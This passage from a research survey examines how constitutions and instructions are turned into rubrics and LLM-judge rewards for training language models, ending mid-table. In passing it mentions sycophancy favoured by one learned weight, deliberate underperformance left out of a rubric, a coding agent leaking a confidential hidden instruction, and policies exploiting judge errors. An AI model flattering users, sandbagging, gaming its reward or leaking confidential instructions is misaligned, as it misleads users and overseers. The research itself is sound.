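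Rewording a principle can also change its meaning. He and colleagues describe the revised torture principle as stricter, but their discussion swaps the original and revised wordings. Their appendix and list of revisions both give "discourage and oppose" as the original, so the revision relaxed the principle. A response previously had to oppose torture and now only has to avoid endorsing it. This probably explains much of the gain in agreement, because readers can argue about whether a cake recipe opposes torture, but it clearly does not condone it. Two other revisions in the table similarly replace a duty to respect something with a ban on violating it.

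Seven annotators checked for such changes, scoring each revision 1 if it mostly preserved the meaning, 0 if they were unsure and −1 if it changed the meaning significantly. For each of the five revisions in the table, most annotators saw no substantial shift. The torture principle had the lowest average, 0.43, and the two about risks and threats to humanity both averaged 1.

The version without training did much worse, and only one of its five revisions passed. Its rewrite of the principle about long-term risks required "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", and the annotators scored it −0.86. Presumably the small model had seen a contentious conversation that involved a song. The requirement is easy to check, since readers of every interpretive school can agree on whether a response contains a song, but it has almost nothing to do with the long-term risks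 facing humanity.

The song is an extreme case of a general problem. Low entropy, like agreement in repeated marking, can come from a shared misreading, because entropy doesn't measure whether a reading matches what the principle's author meant. He et al. acknowledge that their procedure doesn't guarantee a match with the rule-maker's intent, and recommend human review at the end. The annotators are a partial safeguard, though they compared two texts without special knowledge of what Anthropic meant by the first.

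Some principles are also vague on purpose. Legislators often choose broad wording because they can't foresee every circumstance, and a company writing rules for a chatbot has the same reason to do so. Revising a principle until the entropy of readers' interpretations is zero, meaning they all read it the same way, settles the questions its writers left open with whatever answers make readers agree.

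### From a policy to a list of items

OpenAI had earlier tried writing out a policy by hand. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with human raters that motivated the work. OpenAI had asked raters to rank responses to users who mentioned self-harm. Some raters filled a gap in their instructions with their own assumption and preferred responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users in other countries.

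To fix this, OpenAI broke the policy into small true-or-false propositions about a response, such as that it contains a brief apology, states an inability to help, or judges the user. Its rules then ranked combinations of these propositions. A firm refusal should apologise briefly and state an inability to help without judging the user, and any response containing forbidden content was unacceptable. A language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true, and OpenAI added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. The trained model scored 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with not refusing harmless requests, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback.

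The method suited its subject because most of the propositions concern how to refuse, which can be judged from features anyone can see in the text, and because the people who owned the policy wrote the propositions. Deciding which requests to refuse is a harder question of interpretation, which OpenAI handled separately in a content policy.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with a whole constitution and had a model do most of the writing. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the much longer constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 and had it divide the document among sub-agents. The sub-agents picked out the behaviours that each section encourages or warns against and wrote an item for each behaviour. Each item has a quotation from the constitution, a definition of the behaviour, a scale with every level described,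 and notes for the grader. The finished rubric has 329 items, about 60% of which concern avoiding harm or being helpful.

One item checks whether Claude stays firm when a user makes a clever argument for crossing one of the constitution's absolute limits. Under the quoted passage, Claude may admit that it can't immediately counter the argument, but it should still refuse to act on it. A response scores 0 if it stays firm or if no one made such an argument. It scores 1 if it wavers, such as by suggesting that a stronger argument might succeed, and 2 if it crosses the limit or comes close.

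The passage supports distinguishing between finding an argument interesting and wavering, but it doesn't support the scores, which treat breaking an absolute limit as only twice as bad as hedging about it. The rubric as a whole may correct this proportion, because other items penalise breaking particular limits. Still, the constitution doesn't contain a scale, so somebody had to choose one.

### Who checked the translation

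Models did most of the checking too. GPT-5.4-mini scored a fixed set of responses on each item several times, and editor agents looked for inconsistent scores, spot-checked whether the scores reflected the intended behaviour, and reworded items that failed. They then tested each new wording on fresh responses. It had to give consistent scores and preserve the direction of the score gap between responses that people had preferred and responses they had rejected. The second requirement draws on human judgement only indirectly, because Anthropic collected those preferences in 2022 from people who were not applying this constitution.

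Gaebler and colleagues report no study in which people compared the items with the passages they came from. They did change some items themselves, and one of those changes shows why such a study would be useful. The model's first version of the item on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) checked for features such as praising language. Graders could probably have agreed on whether a response contained praise, so the item could easily have passed a check for consistent scoring. But it was a misreading of the principle, because a good poem deserves some praise, and a response is sycophantic when its assessment changes to suit the user. The researchers therefore had the grader remove the user's opinion from the prompt, obtain a fresh response and compare the two assessments.

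The need for checkable items also narrowed the rubric. The researchers sensibly excluded deliberate underperformance, because a grader who sees one response can only guess whether the model could have done better. But this means a behaviour can be left out of training because it is hard to see, however much the people who wrote the constitution cared about it.

### Weighting the items

Some principles in a constitution also conflict with each other. He and colleagues note that in the 2023 version, reducing long-term risk to humanity can conflict with respecting people's independence. Splitting the principles into separate items doesn't settle such conflicts, so the weights given to the items have to. Gaebler and colleagues went back to the whole text to set those weights.

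They worked with three models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model read the full constitution and ranked several responses to the same prompt by picking the best, then the best of the rest, and so on. Each also scored the responses on 89 of the 329 items, mainly those whose scores varied enough in these experiments to be informative. The researchers then gave every response a reward

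*r* = β₁*g*₁ + β₂*g*₂ + … + β₈₉*g*₈₉,

where *g* is the score on an item and β its weight, and chose the weights that made the model's own rankings most probable. The items in this system are explicit. Their relative importance comes from a fairly small model's holistic reading of a long document.

For Gemma, the sycophancy item had a positive weight, so the reward favoured sycophancy even though the constitution explicitly discourages it. Qwen's weight was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. With 89 overlapping items and about 800 rankings per model, a single weight is shaky evidence of what a model prefers. But the result supports itemising, because a person could read the weight's sign and reverse it. In an ordinary reward model, this incentive would have been hidden among billions of parameters.

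The researchers did this and also changed other weights. For each prompt, they selected the response with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model to imitate it. With a heavier penalty on sycophancy, a model's rating of a text depended less on whether the user liked or disliked it, even for a type of text absent from training. Moving weight between the items for liberal and conservative argument shifted the models' politics in the chosen direction, including on topics absent from training. More weight on helpfulness made answers more helpful but also more harmful.

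A further experiment used hiring preferences altered to favour gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the trained model, while the rubric reward mostly didn't. The relevant rubric item records whether a person's gender changed the answer, but not which gender gained, so the reward had little way to learn the stereotype.

These results are good for control, because a developer can get more or less of a behaviour by changing the weight of its item. The experiments don't test whether the 329 items together express what Anthropic meant. They also test the wording of the items less severely than reinforcement learning would, because the models imitated responses from a fixed pool, a limitation that Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge.

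### Rules for reading rules

An argument from legal philosophy suggests that no list of items could fully settle how a principle is interpreted. In *The Concept of Law*, H.L.A. Hart argued that canons of interpretation, of the kind He et al. gave their judges, are themselves general rules in general terms, so they "cannot, any more than other rules, provide for their own interpretation". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes this alongside a concern from Anthropic's researchers that a principle such as doing what is good for humanity leaves its interpretation to the model.

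Every item or note added to a rubric narrows the judge's choice but brings in new general words, so there is always something left to interpret. A judge can't apply "minimise long-term risks for humanity" without deciding what it covers, so a rubric writer might add the item "Does not help anyone obtain a dangerous pathogen". The judge then has to decide what counts as help. If a grading note defines help as information that an ordinary textbook would not contain, the judge still has to decide which textbooks are ordinary.

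Hart held that canons of interpretation can reduce uncertainty but can't eliminate it, and the results from the five judges are close to that. On the equality principle, all twelve strategies lowered disagreement at least slightly, but none brought it below 0.55.

Hart also thought that most general terms have a core of settled meaning, with doubt only at the edges. The size of that core varies a great deal. When the Qwen judge applied different strategies to a principle about existential risks, entropy reached 0.54, compared with only 0.04 for a principle against threatening or aggressive responses. Replacing broad principles with narrow prohibitions can therefore remove a lot of room for misreading, as long as the prohibitions are the right ones.

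Some items end the regress because they rest on facts that a program can check, such as a word count. But those may be the wrong facts to check, as with the landlord's 100 words. It is also hard to think of many countable facts that would settle whether a response minimises long-term risks for humanity.

Another reply comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that a rule's words take their meaning from the value the rule serves. A judge following Dworkin would read each item in light of the principle behind it, which the quotations attached to Gaebler and colleagues' items would make possible. It could then excuse a response that violated the literal wording of a badly written item. But it would be interpreting the broad principle again in every case, and the items were supposed to remove that freedom.

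The most promising reply is that people can settle how to read a principle by deciding particular cases. Hart's best-known example is a rule against vehicles in a park. An authority can decide that a motorcycle may not enter and a pram may, which settles those two cases without defining "vehicle". Caputo draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls such decisions fixed points when they are widely accepted. Sunstein adds that people can often agree on a decision while disagreeing about the reasons for it, which helps when a principle has to apply to people with different values.

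A team at the University of Washington has proposed guiding language models with public judgments about specific cases. They start from real requests for legal advice, ask experts which details matter, and have a model generate versions that each change one of those details, such as the age of the people involved. Members of the public then judge possible responses to each version. Caputo, who now works with the team, suggests combining this method with a constitution. People would choose principles and decide cases generated from them, and their decisions would specify what the principles mean. This is still a proposal, and Caputo calls for experiments to test whether it would work.

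Decided cases also need interpreting, which leads to another regress, as Caputo recognises. Hart describes a father who takes off his hat on entering a church to show his son how to behave, but the boy can't tell from the act alone which parts to copy. Sunstein accepts that any two cases are alike and different in countless ways, so reasoning from one to another requires criteria for which similarities matter. To extend a decision, a judge has to interpret its purpose. The decision about the motorcycle covers an electric scooter if the rule was about danger to walkers, but perhaps not if it was about noise.

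Along with their rules, Gaebler and colleagues gave the grader worked examples with the correct score for 86 of the 89 items, to make grading more consistent and accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 generated those examples, so they reflect a model's reading of the items and add no evidence of what Anthropic intended.

Cases decided by a principle's author would help show whether a revised wording gives the right verdicts, which entropy can't show. They would help even if nobody could say exactly how to extend them to other cases. Suppose a user asks how Roman slave markets worked and the response explains without comment. The response arguably fails the original wording of the torture principle, since it opposes nothing, but it passes the revised wording. The revision has better entropy figures, but it would have them whichever verdict was right. If the principle's author said that the response should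 fail, the revision would be wrong on that point, however many judges agreed that it passes.

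## Judging each item separately

A judge has to apply even a carefully worded item to every response the policy writes, and it usually handles one item per call. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a typical prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. The judge reads the conversation and a single rubric item, writes a short explanation, and returns true or false. If the item contains several requirements, the response has to meet all of them. For the landlord's email, the judge would see the request, the draft and "Does the email give Tuesday as the day?", but not the items on friendliness or length.

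*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of marking, adds a third answer, "cannot assess", for responses that don't contain enough information for a verdict. The developer then has to choose how that answer affects the score. Leaving the item out means that a response loses no points for being vague, but counting it as a fail penalizes a response for an item that may not have applied.

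Evidence conflicts on whether the judge should give its reasons before or after its verdict. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that asking for reasons first raised two models' balanced accuracy by 6.7 to 9.0 points over asking for a verdict alone. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's success rates on items the response meets and on items it fails, so guessing scores 50%. They didn't test putting the reasons after the verdict. Zhang and colleagues did, and that order gave the highest accuracy in five of their eight settings. They suggest that a weak judge may write a faulty explanation and then follow it when it explains first. But giving the verdict first also made the judges more lenient than explaining first did, so they passed more responses that deserved to fail.

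### Scores out of 100 and small programs

A true-or-false mark can't distinguish a barely friendly email from a very friendly one. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the judge instead scores each item from 0 to 100. The score varies between attempts, so the researchers average 25 samples. Marking the filtered training set this way took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with 40 hours for five samples per item. Policies trained with fewer samples did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench but less consistently on FollowBench, where they did worse on constraints about content and situation.

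Finer marks can be less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues replaced true-or-false marks with ratings from 0 to 10, the larger of their two judges became less accurate in all four settings. Policies trained on its ratings still scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings produce fewer ties between responses and so give the algorithm more differences to learn from.

Language models are unreliable at counting letters and words, so Viswanathan and colleagues also use small programs to check some items. A model writes a program only when it is highly confident that code can check the item exactly. The item's mark is the average of the judge's score and the program's result, which is either 0 or 100.

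Averaging the program's score with the judge's is odd when the program can check the item exactly. If the landlord's item is "under 100 words" and the email has 130, the program gives 0. If the judge guesses a score of 90, the average is 45. Averaging makes more sense when the program checks something narrower than the item. In one of the paper's examples, the user wants "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish, and one response mixes a few Spanish words with stray symbols and scraps of other languages. The program gave it 100 and the judge gave it 0.

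The training results don't settle how much the programs help. The model trained without them met every constraint on FollowBench 73.8% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the model trained with them. The drop came from content constraints. On format constraints, where one would expect programs to help most, the model trained without them scored higher (68.7% against 64.0%). When the researchers started from a version of the model that had not been post-trained, leaving out the programs raised the FollowBench score from 51.7% to 55.3%. A program is still the right tool for counting words, but it is less clear whether its result should be combined with a judge's score.

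### Why separate calls should help, and what they cost

A teacher who dislikes the opening of an essay may also mark down its grammar. This is the halo effect, and a judge that marks a whole rubric in one call can make a similar error, because it marks the last item after reading all the others and its own marks for them. With a separate call for each item, a fail on friendliness can't influence the mark for naming the day.

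A halo can still occur with separate calls, because the judge reads the whole email each time and a rude first line can affect how it judges everything else. It isn't clear that models are more prone to this than people. On one set of essays, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports a median halo of 0.19 for model judges, and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. An earlier comparison in the same study, which did not match the scoring scheme, had suggested the opposite, and the researchers treat the question as unresolved.

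Marking each item separately takes more calls. With 16 responses to a prompt and 7.5 items in a rubric, the figures from Gunjal and colleagues' work, a developer needs 120 calls per prompt instead of 16. The cost rises by a smaller factor, because every call about one response begins with the same text. If the item comes last in each call, a server can process the instruction and the response once, store the result, and reuse it for each item. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* confirms that marking one criterion at a time raises cost far less than it raises the number of requests.

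### Marking items together

Zhang and colleagues tested the claim in September 2026. They had two judge models mark two small policies' responses to medical and scientific questions, once with each item judged separately and once with all items in one call. Marking all items in one call lowered accuracy in seven of the eight settings. It made the smaller judge, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, more lenient at every position in the list, especially the early and middle ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Accuracy was measured against the majority vote of three larger, better judges, so it reflects agreement with people only indirectly.

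The effect on training was weaker. Policies trained on joint marks had the higher average in six of 16 comparisons, and many of the differences were smaller than the spread between repeated runs.

Pan and colleagues report a larger gap. When the models gave their reasons first, GPT-4.1 reached 82.2% balanced accuracy on single items and 70.4% on whole checklists, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 77.4% and 69.9%. But the test favours separate marking. Four models first marked whole checklists in one call, and the researchers kept only the items on which they disagreed. The models then marked those items individually, and where all four agreed, as they did on many items, their verdict became the correct answer. The gap on ordinary items is probably smaller.

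Human labels avoid that problem. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used the 50 InFoBench instructions that three experts had marked. The "separate" condition used one call for each yes/no question, and the "batch" condition put all the questions in a single call. The "edited" condition also used separate calls, but added context and three marked examples. The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match in ranking and 0 for no relation. The last column is for a single overall score from 1 to 5, without examples.

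| Judge | Separate | Batch | Edited | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.167 | 0.471 | 0.536 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.445 | 0.166 | 0.426 | 0.470 |

Batching reduced both judges' agreement with the experts by well over half. The judges leaned heavily towards "yes" when they graded items in batches, while their separate answers were distributed more like the experts'. Zhang and colleagues saw the same leniency in their small judge, but these two models are much larger.

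The last column shows that both judges agreed with people slightly better on one overall score than on separate items. The comparison is loose because one measure uses yes/no answers and the other a five-point scale. Huynh and colleagues suspect that counting every "yes" equally ignores how much each question matters to the overall verdict.

Separate marking had a less consistent advantage on student essays. Huynh and colleagues compared it with batch marking on 13 criteria across three essay tasks. For Llama, separate calls were significantly better on 11 criteria and batches on none. For GPT-4o, separate calls were significantly better on six and batches on four, with no significant difference on the other three. Adding context and examples improved GPT-4o's agreement on all 13 criteria, whereas in instruction following it made almost no difference. The example essays answered the same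 task and used the same criteria as the essay being marked, while the InFoBench examples came from other instructions with other questions. A developer who generates a new rubric for every training prompt likewise has no marked examples for the items being graded.

The effect of batching also depends on the length of the material. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had six judges grade several human-labelled items per call. For research reports of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), batching raised or lowered accuracy only slightly. For records of coding agents at work, which average 49,000 tokens, every judge lost accuracy once a call held four or five items, often by more than ten points. A judge searching a long record for several things at once evidently misses some of them.

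### When the neighbours are other people's answers

In *Judged in Company* (October 2026), Xie and Alanwar studied a different kind of batch. They put 25 independent items to mark, such as students' short answers, into one prompt. One student correctly wrote that an organism's optimum condition "is in his range of tolerance". A small Qwen model marked the answer correct when it was graded alone and in one random batch, but only partly correct in two others.

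For five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, reshuffling the batches changed 11–22% of decisions on harmful comments and short answers. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because errors in one direction offset errors in the other. The majority verdict over 15 random batches still differed from the single-item verdict on 8.4–17.8% of decisions, so batching shifts some verdicts consistently, as well as adding noise. On star ratings for reviews, an easy task, only 2.9–3.9% of decisions changed with the batch.

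These percentages don't transfer directly to rubrics. A judge that marks all the items of a rubric together sees only one response, so it has no better or worse answers to compare it with. The text around each item consists of other one-line criteria, which are the same for every response to that prompt. If these criteria raise every response's mark by the same amount, the increase cancels out when GRPO compares the responses.

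But Xie and Alanwar also found that a model's earlier verdicts influence its later ones, and this effect does carry over to rubrics. When they replaced the verdicts a model had already written in a batch with verdicts from another batch, 7–23% of its decisions changed. A judge working down a rubric also reads its own earlier marks, which differ from one response to the next. An email that fails on friendliness could therefore lose the mark for brevity too, while a friendlier email of the same length keeps it.

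*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares judging the items of a single rubric separately and jointly, with up to ten items per rubric. On HealthBench's medical conversations, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the same mark both ways on 88.7% of items. The full set of marks matched in only 36% of conversations, since one changed item breaks the match. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 73.3% of items and 8% of conversations. Items within a rubric therefore do interfere with each other, and for the larger model the effect is near the lower end of what Xie and Alanwar found between single and batched verdicts.

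To address this, the researchers train the judge so that its marks when grading items together match its own marks when grading them separately. This raised item agreement for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 81.9% to 87.4%. It didn't help the 32-billion-parameter model on HealthBench, but it helped that model considerably on scientific questions with graded marks. The method relies on the separate marks being correct, which the other evidence makes reasonable to assume for small judges but doesn't guarantee.

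The choice may matter less with newer judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared both procedures on nine sets of human-labelled responses, using three inexpensive models from 2026, and reached the same main conclusions either way. Separate calls look most worthwhile for small judges and long records. A developer with a strong judge and short emails to mark might reasonably skip them to save money.

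### How often the marks are right

RubricEval, the benchmark from Pan and colleagues, has 3,486 cases, each consisting of an instruction, a response and one item. In the 2,034 easy cases, four models agreed once they looked at the item by itself. In the 1,452 hard cases, two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the first four models' reasons and agreed on an answer. The researchers dropped any case on which o3 and DeepSeek-R1 disagreed.

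GPT-4o, a common choice of judge, scored 84.4% on the easy cases and 56.0% on the hard ones, which is close to guessing. On the hard cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%. o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but it was also used to help set the answers. Two people who checked 160 of the labels agreed with 85% of them, so even a perfect judge might appear to make a fair number of mistakes. The benchmark also excludes items that were easy to agree on from the start, so its scores understate how well a judge would do on a typical checklist.

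Most judges had trouble with five kinds of item: whether a response stays on topic, has the right format structure, meets a quality requirement, completes the task, or keeps to an assigned persona. Except for format, the wording of these items leaves the judge a good deal to decide. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern when two judges marked research reports. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of items about critical analysis and on 14–15% of those about listing things or going into depth.

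The landlord's request for a "short" email is a hard case of this sort. In a test on 100 chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash classify the length of each reply. It recognised 70% of the replies labelled as too brief but only 14% of those labelled as too wordy. A judge like that would pass most rambling emails, whatever the landlord meant by "short".

Humans labeled every item in Peng and colleagues' benchmark, RuVerBench, which has 1,615 items on research reports and 843 on coding agents. The best judge on research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7%, about the same as the human annotators' 94.5%. On coding agents, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4%, just below the annotators' 90.5%. Cheaper models of the kind often used to grade training responses did worse. GPT-OSS-20B scored 85.6% on reports and 72.3% on coding. Developers can also train a model specifically to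 judge items, as the RIFL team did.

Judges were weak on items about logic and facts when grading reports, and on items about tool use and standing rules when grading coding agents. In one case, a user asked an agent to paste a secret key from a file. The agent refused, but in doing so it revealed a hidden instruction it was supposed to keep confidential. The item being graded was whether the agent had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answered yes, on the grounds that the agent had refused to reveal secrets.

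Peng and colleagues found two main patterns in the errors. Some judges accepted partial evidence as enough, and others added requirements that the item didn't contain. For example, if an item requires the email to name Tuesday, the first kind of judge might pass "early next week", and the second might fail "Tuesday" for lacking a date. Adding a requirement is a misreading, and it happened even with items that people had written and checked for clarity. Breaking an instruction into items leaves less room for misreading but does not eliminate it.

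How strictly a judge applies a rubric also depends on its prompt. Telling judges to require that each item be met explicitly and completely raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on coding items by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The developer who writes the prompt is therefore also interpreting the rubric, perhaps without realising it.

### Repeating a mark and getting it right

Repeated grading helps when a judge marks the same item differently on each attempt. Peng and colleagues had judges vote several times on each item and found that accuracy rose, with most of the gain coming within three to five votes. But neither more votes nor averaging 25 scores can correct an error that the judge makes every time, and a policy can learn to exploit such errors during training.

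In the study of rubric interference, researchers repeated the marking with different random seeds, and every judge agreed with itself at a rate of at least 0.98. Yet the Qwen 32B judge gave opposite answers on about one HealthBench item in nine when it marked items separately rather than jointly. At least one procedure must be wrong on each of those items, even though both would score nearly perfectly on a repeat test.

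Agreement between different judges is somewhat better evidence than a judge's agreement with itself, but how much better depends on the items. In RuVerBench, the three leading judges' mistakes overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, by contrast, judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets that used graded criteria. On learners' essays, agreement averaged 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

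The contrast probably arises because Peng and colleagues first removed ambiguous items, about 6% of the total, and gave their annotators a detailed guideline. In the other study, the judges had only the wording of each criterion, while the raters had their own instructions. When wording is vague, models may well agree on an interpretation that the raters did not share.

Repeat tests do give some evidence of how clear the items are. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) studied rubrics that models wrote for software fixes after exploring the code. They took 100 items from each of two models and had GPT-5 mark each item five times on the same fix. The marks were inconsistent for 2% of the items written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those written by Qwen3-32B. The exact difference is uncertain with so few items, but it fits the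 researchers' view that better rubric writers produce clearer items, which leave the judge less to interpret.

A clear item can still ask for the wrong thing, as with the landlord's 100 words. The researchers also scored the human developers' own fixes, all of which pass the projects' tests. These averaged 0.82 out of 1 on Sonnet 4.5's rubrics, and one recurring reason for lost marks was that items were too specific about where in the code the change should go. The researchers then examined model-written fixes that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5 classed 54% of the failed items as identifying a plausible problem that the tests had missed, and the other 46% as being of little use, for instance because they were redundant or demanded one particular solution.

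For example, without access to the code, the writer produced an item about changing the part of the parser that handles relational operators and leaving unrelated operators alone. After exploring the code, it wrote one requiring a "visit_Compare" method in a named class. The second item is much easier to mark, and GPT-5 would probably give the same answer five times out of five. But a developer who fixed the bug properly somewhere else would fail it.

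## Combining the verdicts into a reward and what training on it gains

Marking leaves the developer with a row of verdicts for each response, but the training algorithm needs a single number. Developers mostly get it in one of three ways. Suppose a rubric has *k* items. For each item, let *c* be 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails, and let *w* be the item's weight. The weighted share of items satisfied is

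*r* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ).

Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. An all-or-nothing reward multiplies the verdicts instead:

*r* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₖ.

A response then earns 1 if it passes every item and 0 otherwise, and the weights drop out. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list with its weights and returns one score:

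*r* = *f*(prompt, response, items, weights).

The judge gives one score based on the whole list, so *f* has no explicit formula. Gunjal and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 10 and rescaled it to between 0 and 1.

### What the landlord's email earns

Suppose the rubric for the landlord's email has three items: it gives the day and hours (weight 5), it has under 100 words (3), and it is friendly (2). Each of these emails fails one item:

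| Email | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 5, 2, 3 | Equal weights | All-or-nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blunt and short, with day and hours | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Friendly, 130 words, with day and hours | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Friendly and short, no day or hours | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0 |

With the original weights, the blunt email scores higher than the friendly long one. Swapping the last two weights reverses the order, although the items and the judge's marks stay the same. In a DPO preference pair, the blunt email would be "chosen" under the original weights and "rejected" under the swapped ones. The landlord asked for a "short, friendly email" without ranking the two adjectives, so whoever sets the weights is interpreting the request as much as whoever writes the items.

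A small difference in weights can matter as much as a large one. The usual form of GRPO, set out in *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), takes the difference between each response's reward and the group average and divides it by the group's standard deviation. If a group contained only the first two emails, rewards of 0.8 and 0.7 would become +1 and −1, and so would rewards of 0.8 and 0.2. In larger groups, the sizes of the gaps matter only relative to one another.

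With equal weights, nobody has to rank the adjectives, but the email that doesn't give a day earns the same reward as the other two, even though that email is useless to a tenant. *Rubrics to Tokens* calls this problem reward ambiguity, meaning that very different responses can earn the same score by satisfying different items. The all-or-nothing column shows the opposite problem, reward sparsity. If every email in a group earns 0, the policy learns nothing from that group, which happens often when the policy is weak or the list is long.

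A badly chosen item also does more harm under all-or-nothing rewards. If the landlord only meant "don't ramble", a good 130-word email that breaks the 100-word limit loses three-tenths of the reward under the weighted share and all of it under all-or-nothing.

### Equal weights without equal influence

A rubric item's assigned weight may not match its actual influence in training. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define an item's gain as its average mark on responses that truly satisfy it minus its average mark on those that don't. The item's actual influence on the reward is its weight multiplied by its gain.

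Suppose a judge marks items from 0 to 1. Its scores separate emails sharply on length, averaging 0.9 for those under the limit and 0.1 for those over it. They separate emails only weakly on friendliness, averaging 0.6 for friendly emails and 0.4 for unfriendly ones. The gains are 0.8 and 0.2, so with equal weights length counts four times as much as friendliness. Even if the landlord thought friendliness mattered more and set the weights at 3 for friendliness and 2 for length, length would still have more influence (1.6 against 0.6).

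Yes/no marks have the same problem, because a judge that often gets an item wrong separates good from bad responses less sharply. On a dataset with a correct label for every item, Fan and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter judge's yes/no marks had an average gain of 0.71 (a perfect judge would have a gain of 1 on every item), with a standard deviation of about 0.37 between items. They expect judges to be less decisive about ambiguous criteria. If so, the vague items in a rubric tend to lose influence to the countable ones, whatever the rubric writer intended.

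Rescaling the marks so that every item has the same gain removes the imbalance but can make the rankings less accurate. Fan and colleagues tried this using the correct labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. For the judge's continuous scores, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. One reason is that dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that item's marks. The imbalance is therefore partly useful, because it gives less weight to items the judge marks badly.

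Of the methods they compared, capping how far any one item can separate two responses produced the best rankings. They count a ranking as correct when the response that satisfies more items comes first. This treats every item as equally important, so it can't show whether a set of weights matches what the instruction's writer wanted.

### When one item can pay for another

The email without a day earns 0.5 under the original weights because brevity and friendliness make up for the missing day. A gate can prevent this. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails any essential item or only partly satisfies two or more essential items. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum, provided the response has no gross format fault such as a repetition loop. If the day and hours are essential, the third email gets 0 and the first two keep their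 0.8 and 0.7. Someone still has to decide which items are essential.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures how compensation between items affects medical advice. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics with a weighted sum and tested it on HealthBench. Its score on the criteria specific to each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The researchers had kept a second set of criteria out of training. These were physician-written consensus criteria, which assess whether the response gets the main decision right, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. The model's score on them fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

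The researchers then kept the wording of the training criteria and changed only how they combined the verdicts. Giving credit for a group of related criteria only when all of them held raised the physicians' score to 34.9, and having the judge give one score for the whole list raised it to 36.7. Shortening the answers by 42% gave 27.1, and changing the weights gave 25.3. Their own method, which rewrites each group as a single requirement with a condition that voids it, reached 36.8.

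This is good evidence that adding up separate marks does harm, at least in medicine, but weaker evidence that addition is the main cause of the loss, because every alternative recovered less than 40% of it. The paper attributes the remaining gap to addition between groups. But a version with a single group, which had nothing to add, ended at 36.9. That version may have learned less, because in about two-thirds of its sampled sets, all the responses got identical rewards. Giving the whole list a single score also involved no addition, and it did no better. Some of the loss probably comes from the content of the criteria, or from how the training judge reads them.

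### The same judge with and without a list

Anyone arguing for rubric training has to show that it does better than asking a judge for an overall score. RLCF offers an unusually direct comparison. For their 130,000 instructions, Viswanathan and colleagues scored each response in a pair by the weighted average of its item marks and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those pairs with DPO for two passes.

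The filter doesn't use the weights, so it can keep a pair because of a large difference on a minor item. It would probably keep the first two emails in the landlord's example, which differ sharply in length and friendliness. The weights would then determine which one the policy learned to prefer.

For comparison, they gave the same 72-billion-parameter judge nearly the same prompt without a checklist and again averaged 25 scores. They also had the judge rate four fixed qualities (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty) and tried two reward models, ArmoRM and Skywork. Two of the four benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, measure how often a judge prefers the policy's answer to one from GPT-4.

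| Source of the training signal | IFEval average | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
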